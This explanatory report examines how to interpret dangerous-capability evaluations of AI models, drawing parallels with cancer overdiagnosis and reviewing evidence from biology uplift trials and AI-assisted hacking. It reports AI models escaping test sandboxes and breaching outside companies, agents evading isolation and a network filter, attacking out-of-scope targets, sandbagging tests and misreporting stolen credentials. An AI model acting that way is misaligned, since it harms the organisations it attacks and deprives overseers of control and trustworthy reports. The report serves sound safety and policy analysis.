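# Responding to dangerous-capability findings that may never lead to harm

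## What does a dangerous-capability result show, and what does it leave open?

Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and several government institutes test these models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, usually cover biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and a model's capacity to act for long periods without human direction. Developers run most of these tests before releasing a model, and the results influence whether they release it, to whom, and with what protections.

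A dangerous-capability result shows that harm is possible, but not whether it will happen. Anyone who has to act on the result faces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Doctors face a similar problem because screening finds some real tumours that would never have made the patient ill.

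### From a test score to a threshold

Evaluations differ in how closely they resemble the feared event. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common approaches. The one that takes the fewest resources compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model does worse on biology questions, for example, it is probably no more dangerous. A bottleneck assessment tests the model for one skill whose absence, experts believe, holds attackers back, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. In a threat simulation, volunteers carry out a harmless version of a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare success rates.

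The gap between those success rates is uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people working with the AI and H is the performance of people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. A value of 1 means the model adds nothing. If nobody succeeds without the AI, H is zero and the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the result needs the closest scrutiny. The ratio needs to be read alongside H, because a value of 5 could mean a rise from one chance in a million to only five in a million.

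Nobody can ethically run the real attack, so testers use stand-ins, such as growing a low-risk bacterium instead of a dangerous one. It is uncertain how well results on the stand-in predict results on the real task.

Developers connect results with action by setting capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger protection. A typical threshold is the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making and using a biological or chemical weapon. Setting the threshold early lets the company decide what would count as alarming before it has a finished product and a launch date to defend.

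Safeguards are any measures that make misuse, theft or unsafe behaviour of a model less likely or less damaging. One common safeguard is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that flags or blocks risky requests to the model and risky answers from it. People look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, the developer cannot withdraw access later, whatever new tests reveal.

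### Between the score and the injury

A threshold of this kind concerns a capability, something the model can do, which is several steps removed from harm. Safety engineers distinguish these steps using definitions set out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. A capability becomes a hazard when it could lead to injury in some realistic setting, and harm is the injury itself. Much of the difficulty concerns latent hazards, which are real abilities or flaws that could cause harm but have not done so and may never.

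A series of things has to go wrong before a capability leads to harm. The table lists these steps for an imaginary case, a biological attack by one person using a model that did very well in testing. The probabilities are invented, and each is the chance of that step happening if all the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Invented probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The ability seen in the test carries over to the real task | 0.9 | 0.9 |
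| A willing person makes a serious attempt this year | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| That person has access to the model and gets past its safeguards | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| The model supplies something the person lacked (real uplift) | 0.3 | 0.0054 |
| The person also has the materials and the manual skill | 0.05 | 0.00027 |
| Other defences fail, such as policing or checks on DNA orders | 0.2 | 0.000054 |

The risk comes to about one in 18,500 per year. A perfect test would raise the top row from 0.9 to 1, which would increase the risk only slightly, to about one in 16,700. A strong test result can accompany a small risk because the test provides evidence about only one or two of the rows.

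Now change the number of attempts. Suppose the ability is in hacking, and 5,000 people try in a year, each facing the same odds in the last four rows. Those rows multiply to 0.0006 per attempt. If the ability carries over to real targets, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0006)^5000, or about 95%. Allowing for the 10% chance that it does not carry over brings the figure to about 86%. (The 0.9 stays outside the power because the ability is either there for all 5,000 or for none of them. The sum also treats the attempts as independent, which real ones would not quite be.)

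A very large loss also reverses the conclusion. In the single-attacker case, the expected rate is 0.000054 attacks per year. If the attack would kill ten people, the expected toll is 0.00054 deaths a year, and few people would think that justifies an expensive restriction. If it would kill a million, the expected toll is 54 deaths a year, even though the attack almost certainly will not happen in any given year.

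Chains like this one look more precise than they are, because errors in the guesses multiply. If each of the five lower guesses should be twice as large, the true risk is 32 times larger, about one in 580. The rows also depend on who is trying, so the same test score can go with quite different risks. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, pictures each actor on a ladder below a gate, the point at which the harm becomes feasible. A state laboratory starts near the top, with staff, money and materials, and may need little from a model. A novice starts near the bottom and may not reach the gate even if the model lifts them several rungs.

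In biology, a model's help with writing a protocol may not carry over to laboratory work. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. The trial gives some reason to think that the row for materials and skill describes a real barrier. It gives weaker reason to think the models didn't help, because a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, and the models are now more than a year old.

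The chain is shorter in computing. An attacker needs no pathogen or laboratory, and may not be a person. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. This didn't require an attempt by a malicious outsider, so the second row of the table, the willing person, does not apply to such a case.

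### Why failing a test tells more than passing it

In the essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Righetti (2024) imagines a chief executive who wants to know whether a new model could help terrorists make a virus. The model scores in the top 1% on Biology Olympiad questions, but this is weak evidence that it could help, because anyone can look up such facts. On a harder test, with questions that a web search can't answer, models did about as well as doctoral students, but recalling facts is still very different from making a virus. In the next test, the model has to work out why a laboratory procedure failed. Models at the time did far worse on this than a doctoral-level researcher, so the executive could relax.

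Tests of this sort are better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. Troubleshooting a procedure is easier than guiding a novice through all of a weapon's production, so a model that cannot troubleshoot almost certainly cannot guide the novice, but one that can troubleshoot may or may not be able to. One developer, quoted in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, makes the same point about its hacking challenges, which it calls "rule-out evaluations". It says that a model without the skills is unlikely to be much use to an attacker, while consistent success is probably only a minimum requirement for danger.

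The reassurance that Righetti's executive took in 2024 also did not last long. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. But nobody had shown in the meantime that a novice with a chatbot could produce a weapon. A novice might not know what to ask, might contaminate every sample, or might never find a laboratory.

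Righetti proposes a randomised trial that could produce a convincing positive result. Non-experts would each get $50,000 and a secure laboratory fitted out like a garage, and would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. He admits that people could still disagree over whether a 5% success rate is frightening enough or whether it would take 50%, so he suggests that experts and decision-makers agree beforehand on which results would justify costly action.

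Evaluations also miss dangers. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a model that exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in one evaluation, then 71% on a single attempt after other researchers changed its tools. Models can also deliberately underperform in tests. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that overlooking a dangerous model is a worse mistake than raising a false alarm.

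### "We cannot rule it out"

A developer whose model has passed the easier tests, and who has no results from anything like Righetti's trial, has lost its earlier evidence that the model is safe without gaining evidence that it is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic was in this position in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Testing had not definitively shown that the model had reached the company's thresholds for weapons-related abilities, but the company could not rule out that further testing would, and it released the model with heightened protection.

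A developer can truthfully say "we cannot rule it out" about a harmless model, because that claim describes the state of the evidence, whereas "we have shown it" describes the model. A precautionary safeguard is a measure that a developer adopts because it cannot exclude a danger, before anyone has shown that the danger exists. The other main option is monitoring, in which the developer leaves the hazard in place, watches it, and acts if a stated sign appears. Doctors do this in active surveillance, where they test a patient regularly instead of treating immediately, and treat only if the disease advances.

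Ruling out a capability can take hundreds of trials. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* treats the claim that a capability is absent as a hypothesis test. The tester chooses the highest success rate they would tolerate, runs independent trials, and checks whether so few successes would be unlikely if the true rate were that high. A model with a true success rate of almost 14% would still fail 20 trials in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a success rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 failures in a row, and even then the conclusion covers only the tasks, prompts and tools that the tester used.

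*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. If that is right, "we cannot rule it out" is true of almost any advanced model, so the phrase alone gives little help in deciding what to do. It becomes useful when the developer also says how probable it thinks the danger is and which result would change its mind.

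### When an alarm sounds and nothing happens

Suppose a developer announces a worrying result and tightens its safeguards, and two years later nobody can point to any harm. There are four explanations.

A dangerous-capability result may be a false positive, which is an alarm about something that is not there. A safety classifier produces one when it flags a harmless request. In a capability test, a model might have picked up the test questions in training and so appear to have a skill it lacks. The share of a good test's positive results that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the thing being tested for is among everything tested. Woolf and Harris give a medical example in *The Harms of Screening*. A disease affects 0.6% of the people tested. The test has 90% sensitivity, so it catches 90% of the people who have the disease, and 96% specificity, so it clears 96%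 of those who do not. Of every 1,000 people tested, 6 are ill, and the test finds about 5 of them. It also wrongly flags 4% of the 994 who are well, or about 40 people. Roughly 88% of the 45 or so positive results are therefore false.

Most of the positive results come from healthy people because the disease is rare, not because the test is faulty. If half the people tested were ill, about 96% of the positive results would be correct. Nobody knows what share of AI models have a given dangerous capability, but it presumably rises as models improve, so a positive result from the same test may be more credible this year than it was two years ago. False alarms are likely to remain a problem for safety classifiers, because so few of the requests they screen come from would-be attackers.

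The ability may have been real even though nobody ever used it to do harm. The medical counterpart is overdiagnosis, the correct detection of a real abnormality that would never have caused harm. People often confuse overdiagnosis with a false positive. A more accurate test reduces false positives but does nothing about overdiagnosis, because the finding was correct and people were wrong about what would follow from it. A more sensitive test may even find more harmless abnormalities. In the table above, a developer in this situation was right about the top row and too pessimistic about one of the others.

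The response may also have prevented the harm. The classifier may have stopped the one person who would have succeeded, or defenders may have repaired the software before anyone attacked it.

Lastly, an attacker may still be preparing, or an attack may already have caused harm without anyone tracing it to a model. Bengio and colleagues note that incident reports rarely let anyone confidently attribute cyberattacks to AI, because a rise in attacks may come from AI help or something unrelated, and a rise in recorded attacks may reflect better detection.

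From outside, all four explanations look the same, because each leaves a record of an alarm followed by no known injury. The evidence that would distinguish them is mostly hard to observe. Knowing that the response worked requires knowing what would have happened without it, and people who give up after a refusal seldom report it. A better test can expose a false positive, but it cannot show whether a real capability went unmisused because nobody wanted to misuse it or because a safeguard stopped them. Bengio and colleagues add that sparse incident reporting and monitoring make it hard to judge how much current practices reduce risk. The explanation matters because a developer could have spared its users the restrictions if the alarm was false or nobody wished to misuse the model, but lifting them would invite harm if they were what prevented it.

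## Have alarming results been followed by harm?

In computer security, harm has followed alarming results within months. In biology, nobody has publicly identified an attack that an AI model helped someone carry out. The oldest case is easier to judge than either of these. OpenAI held back a text generator in 2019 and lifted the restriction nine months later, so anyone could see what followed.

### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

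In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model could continue a passage of English for several paragraphs in a matching style. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse and spam. The company had little evidence that anyone would, and its worry came largely from how good the samples looked.

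OpenAI first published a version of GPT-2 less than a tenth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, and used the intervals to study misuse with outside partners. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of articles the model wrote. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the August version's 6.72. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detection software detected about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI also found people discussing misuse on public forums, but in November it said it had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse.

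By then the restriction was much less effective, because two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI's restriction on GPT-2 is unlikely to explain the lack of harm, at least after November 2019, because anyone could download the model from then on and still no notable harm came to light. More likely, the model's ability was real but not very useful, since propagandists could already write or hire writers, and GPT-2's text often became incoherent.

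The fear was still reasonable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations, scams and fraud among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI had foreseen a real kind of harm, but the model it was worried about was too weak to cause much of it.

### Biology: the warnings

The early studies in biology were small, and the most alarming of them had no comparison group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews them. In the first, from 2023, a few groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but they had not checked what the students could have found on the internet alone. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, made that comparison with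 45 participants, and the teams with a model did not write significantly better plans. OpenAI ran a similar study with 100 people, half of them with doctorates in biology, and found no statistically significant benefit from using a model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not say clearly whether the difference could be due to chance.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concern. They also objected that these studies tested only access to information, which by some estimates only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials to use. They wanted researchers to analyse the whole chain of steps from information to harm, and to pay more attention to specialised biological tools than to general chatbots.

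Their conclusion was fair for the models of 2024, and they left open what later models might do. But with so few participants, the lack of a significant difference was less reassuring than it sounded.

The next alarm came five months later, in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with precautionary safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the results that led to those safeguards. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on tasks that stand in for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside red-teamers, experts who try to get dangerous help from a model, told the company that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

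Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) makes the case more fully and serves as a reply to sceptics, though it does not name Peppin and colleagues. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. Anthropic argued that this result updated the older finding of no difference, because the models had improved so much since 2023.

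Anthropic called such trials imperfect proxies. Its only laboratory evidence was a 2024 pilot in which eight people did basic procedures, and it saw no uplift. All eight did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet to help them, and the company took this as a hint that hands-on skill might be a smaller obstacle than many believed.

Experts who test the models have continued to raise alarms. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises what several of them told the New York Times in April. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said one chatbot had given him steps towards an attack without being asked for them. The chatbot's maker added safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected public information and did not enable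 real-world harm. Sceptics make a similar argument, but the same companies were strengthening their safeguards because they could not rule out the danger.

Reactions like Relman's are poor evidence of uplift, because a microbiologist can tell a good answer from a merely plausible one and a novice often can't. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on a test of virology troubleshooting. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Novices who took the test with a model's help scored 28%, less than they would have scored by copying the model's answers.

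The 28% comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the data company Scale AI and their collaborators. They compared novices with and without models on eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The uplift was large in relative terms, but *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post by Thinking A.I.des, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so the novices still got most of their answers wrong.

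### Biology: the laboratory trial

The best evidence on whether any of this carries over to a laboratory is the trial that CSIS cites, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One of the paper's senior authors is Righetti, who in 2024 had called for such a trial.

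The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. One of these models was Opus 4, which had alarmed Anthropic a few weeks earlier.

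Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes. Participants received safety training but no protocols or instruction in using the equipment, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

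The main measure, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

This comparison is weak evidence because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

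The AI group tended to do better on other measures. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps across the four later tasks. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that a novice with AI would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task of this kind as a novice without it. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model's assumptions are right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help might have made people somewhat less likely to succeed, or it might have more than doubled their chances. Under the model, the probability that it helped at all is about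 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after the main result had come out weak, which is a reason to treat the estimate with caution. The analysis does make it unlikely that the AI models of that summer had a very large effect, such as a fivefold one.

The participants' experience was consistent with a modest effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Joe Torres, another senior author, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

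The design left out some obstacles a real attacker would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous process. But real attackers could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help, and they would presumably be more determined than students paid by the hour. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case.

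### Is laboratory skill a lasting barrier?

The trial did not establish why novices failed, and the reason affects how long its result will stay reassuring. Better chatbots could change the result a lot if the chatbots' mistakes stopped the novices, but may change little if the novices lacked hands-on skill.

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI helps with research and planning, but most of the later steps are physical and depend on skills that people learn only by practice. If a process has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing them all is less than 1%.

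That calculation assumes one try at each step. With three independent tries at each, the chance of getting through a step rises to 87.5%, and the chance of completing all seven rises to about 39%. Real attempts are not independent, because someone who lacks a skill may fail in the same way every time. A failed attempt also uses up materials and may attract attention. Still, the strength of her argument depends heavily on whether an attacker can start again after failing.

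Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak take the opposite view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published in October 2026 by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection.

A reanalysis of the trial gives their side some support. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reexamined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing anything by hand. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct pieces and only 12 went on to succeed, which made the handwork look like the obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination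 and method that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original coding.

The 29 may have been the more able participants, so 41% probably overstates the ability of the group as a whole. But choosing the pieces is a problem a computer can solve, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but they are inferring how people would perform from a test of models, and that kind of inference has been unreliable before. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public.

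Automation may remove the need for hands-on laboratory skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. Humans built and stocked the laboratory and dealt with some equipment failures, and it handled only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals. Turner notes that the work does not establish that a novice could do anything dangerous with such a system.

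Even a strongly positive trial would move estimates of the overall risk less than one might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they associated this result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because they thought the other barriers would still hold.

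### Biology: what has happened since

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted in February 2026 that no AI-enabled biological attack had happened. In October, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a weapons project or made a pathogen on its own initiative.

There have been suspicious cases, but they are hard to interpret. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five instances of possible biological misuse, which Wain-Hobson reviews critically in *Anthropic Park*. One concerned a grant application for work at a military research institute to make the chikungunya virus more harmful. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. In another, a researcher at a credible institution was planning work on a bird flu virus with pandemic potential, and Anthropic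 judged that Claude had provided "primarily clerical assistance".

The people in both cases were trained scientists, not the novices around whom developers have built their thresholds and trials. The New York Times reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate, because work towards a vaccine can look much like work towards a weapon. The company chose caution, but even with access to the conversations it could not tell whether it had stopped an attack or interrupted a scientist.

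Governments are still acting on the warnings. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant, in part, to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

### Hacking: from warning to event

Criminals were using AI models to attack computer systems by the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool. It also describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written.

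In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The model also made mistakes, such as listing login details as obtained when they did not work. The company banned the accounts and told the victims.

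The approach spread despite bans. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now works this way. One actor, which it links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

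These victims are real, but it is less certain how much of the harm is due to AI. ShinyHunters was stealing data before it had such tools, and there is no comparison group of criminals working without them. Anthropic infers uplift from the speed and scale of the operations, which is plausible when a single operator sustains a campaign that used to need a skilled team. However, Anthropic is reporting on its own product, using cases it selected as the most notable.

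Much of the harm came from models that Anthropic had judged safe enough to sell widely. The company found the attackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable, the more capable models that had caused the most concern and that carry stronger safeguards against such use. Those safeguards may have worked, or the attackers may have got what they needed from the less capable models.

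### When the models were the intruders

OpenAI's agents did harm in another way. As the first section mentioned, they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Those agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test would score them.

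On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, some as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency, one of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious program that ran on 15 systems. The company disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The tests meant to reveal the danger had given the models the opportunity to cause it.

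OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, and Anthropic halted its external hacking evaluations. Despite these steps, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then paused further work with its most capable models.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had warned about the pace of change, estimating in May 2026 from METR's data that the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time was doubling about every four months. In September it reported on an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model. According to The Next Web, the model attacked targets outside its permitted scope, without being asked, in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI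 model, was 6.3%. The institute had switched off OpenAI's hacking classifiers, so the figures reflect the model's tendencies more than the risk the released version poses to the public. But the events of July make it hard to dismiss the figures as an artefact of the simulation.

### How much a quiet record can rule out

The contrast between the two fields is partly due to how often people attempt attacks. Anthropic alone banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Attempts at biological attack are very rare, so an equally dangerous ability in biology could exist for years without leading to harm.

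The lack of any known AI-assisted biological attack rules out only high attack rates. If such attacks happen at a steady average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in 18 months, roughly the time since the release of Opus 4, is e^(−1.5r). That chance is below 5% only if r is above 2. The record is therefore good evidence against two or more attacks a year, but almost no evidence against one a decade, because at that rate there would be an 86% chance of seeing none so far. If investigators would recognise only half of such attacks as AI-assisted, the record excludes only rates above four a year.

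For most of that time, developers also had safeguards in place. The lack of reported harm is therefore evidence about models behind classifiers, and weaker evidence about what would happen without them. A year without reported harm after the release of an open-weight model as capable in biology as Opus 4 would be more informative.

Waiting for a longer record is also a problem because the models change in the meantime. Hong and colleagues ran their trial between June and August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By November 2026, when Rodriguez and colleagues had worked out where the participants went wrong, newer models had stopped making several of the errors responsible.

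## How does medicine choose between treating and watching?

Cancer doctors have had decades to learn which alarming results lead to harm, while AI developers have had only a few years. Doctors have seen enough patients to estimate how often a tumour found by screening would have stayed harmless, and they have run trials that compare immediate treatment with active surveillance.

Doctors ran these trials because treatment can do lasting damage. Surgery and radiotherapy for prostate cancer, for example, can affect a man's bladder, bowel and sexual function. A man whose tumour would never have harmed him takes on those risks without any benefit.

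### Why screening finds harmless tumours

Screening means testing people who have no symptoms. It can find a tumour only while the tumour is large enough to show up but has not yet caused symptoms, and slow tumours spend longer at that stage. Suppose that each year 100 people develop a slow tumour that stays at this stage for ten years, and another 100 develop a fast one that stays there for one year. On any day, about 1,000 people have a slow tumour that a test could find, and about 100 have a fast one. A single round of screening would therefore find about ten slow tumours for every fast one, although both kinds develop equally often.

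This effect, called length bias, makes screening look more effective than it is, because patients whose tumours are found by screening tend to have milder disease and would have done better anyway.

Early detection also lengthens measured survival, even when it doesn't delay death. Suppose a man's cancer would cause symptoms at 67 and kill him at 70. Without screening, he survives three years after his diagnosis. If screening finds the cancer at 62 and treatment makes no difference, he still dies at 70, but eight years after his diagnosis. Among men like him, screening raises five-year survival from 0% to 100% without extending anyone's life. Because of this lead-time bias, researchers compare death rates among everyone offered screening, not survival among those diagnosed.

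Screening found the man's tumour five years before symptoms would have led to a diagnosis, and this interval is his lead time. *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes* defines a person as overdiagnosed if their lead time is longer than the time they have left to live. If the man had died of a heart attack at 65, he would have been overdiagnosed, even though his tumour was the same. Overdiagnosis therefore depends on what else might happen to the patient as well as on the disease.

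### Estimating overdiagnosis

Doctors can almost never tell which of their patients are overdiagnosed, because once a patient has been treated, nobody can find out what the tumour would have done without treatment. Researchers instead estimate how many people in a whole group are overdiagnosed, most directly through a randomised trial of screening. The screened and unscreened groups should develop about the same number of harmful cancers, so any extra cases in the screened group may be overdiagnosed.

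The researchers then have to wait, because screening also brings forward diagnoses that would have come later. Suppose 100 people in a group would develop symptoms of cancer each year, and a test at the start of each year finds every tumour up to three years before symptoms. The first round finds 300 tumours and each of the next nine finds 100. If screening then stops, nobody develops symptoms in years 11 and 12, because the tests have already found those cancers. A researcher who stops counting after ten years sees 1,200 cancers where there would have been 1,000 without screening, an excess of 20%. After 12 years, the total is 1,200 with or without screening. If each round had also found ten harmless tumours, an excess of 100 overdiagnosed cases would remain.

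Duffy and Parmar (2013), in *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, simulated a screening programme in which nobody was overdiagnosed and the average lead time was 40 months. Lead time alone still had a major effect on the number of cases, and only long follow-up could correct for it.

Researchers who can't wait that long have to estimate the lead time, and their results can depend heavily on that estimate. In an Italian screening programme, there were 36.2% more breast cancers than would have been expected without screening. *Estimate of overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography* reports that correcting for lead time reduced the excess to 4.6%. In an earlier study by Jonsson and colleagues, a similar correction made almost no difference. Oke, Nicholson and Stevens (2018), in an abstract for a symposium on medical prediction models, noted that researchers had not agreed on how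 to calculate the excess even in a randomised trial.

Without a trial, researchers look for a disease that doctors diagnose more and more often while the number of deaths stays flat. This pattern is weaker evidence than a trial, because better treatment could be holding deaths down while the disease really does become more common. It is more convincing if treatment has not improved much and diagnoses fall again when people stop looking for the disease.

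### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not cover thyroid cancer, but ultrasound scans were cheap and many healthy people had their necks scanned. Park, Oh and colleagues (2016) examined the medical records of 5,796 patients to study the effect of these scans in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea*.

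Between 1999 and 2008, new diagnoses of thyroid cancer rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people. Tumours smaller than 20 mm accounted for 94.4% of the increase. The share of cases that doctors recorded as found by screening rose from 15% to 56%, and the median tumour size fell from 18 mm to 8 mm. Deaths from the disease stayed stable, although treatment had not improved much.

About 62% of the increase came from cancers that had grown just beyond the thyroid or reached nearby lymph nodes, which would be a bad sign in many other cancers. Some researchers elsewhere have doubted that overdiagnosis is the main explanation, partly because large thyroid tumours also became more common in the United States. In the Korean records, however, tumours of 30 mm or more hardly increased.

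*Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) adds a finding that fits length bias well. Anaplastic thyroid cancer, a rare and very aggressive form, was no more common in 2016 than in 1999. The increase was overwhelmingly in papillary cancer, which usually grows slowly.

Most patients had surgery. Lumley (2014), in *What overdiagnosis looks like*, quotes an analysis of insurance claims for more than 15,000 Koreans who had thyroid operations. Of these, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that disrupts the body's calcium levels, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. Most people who have the surgery also need replacement hormones for life.

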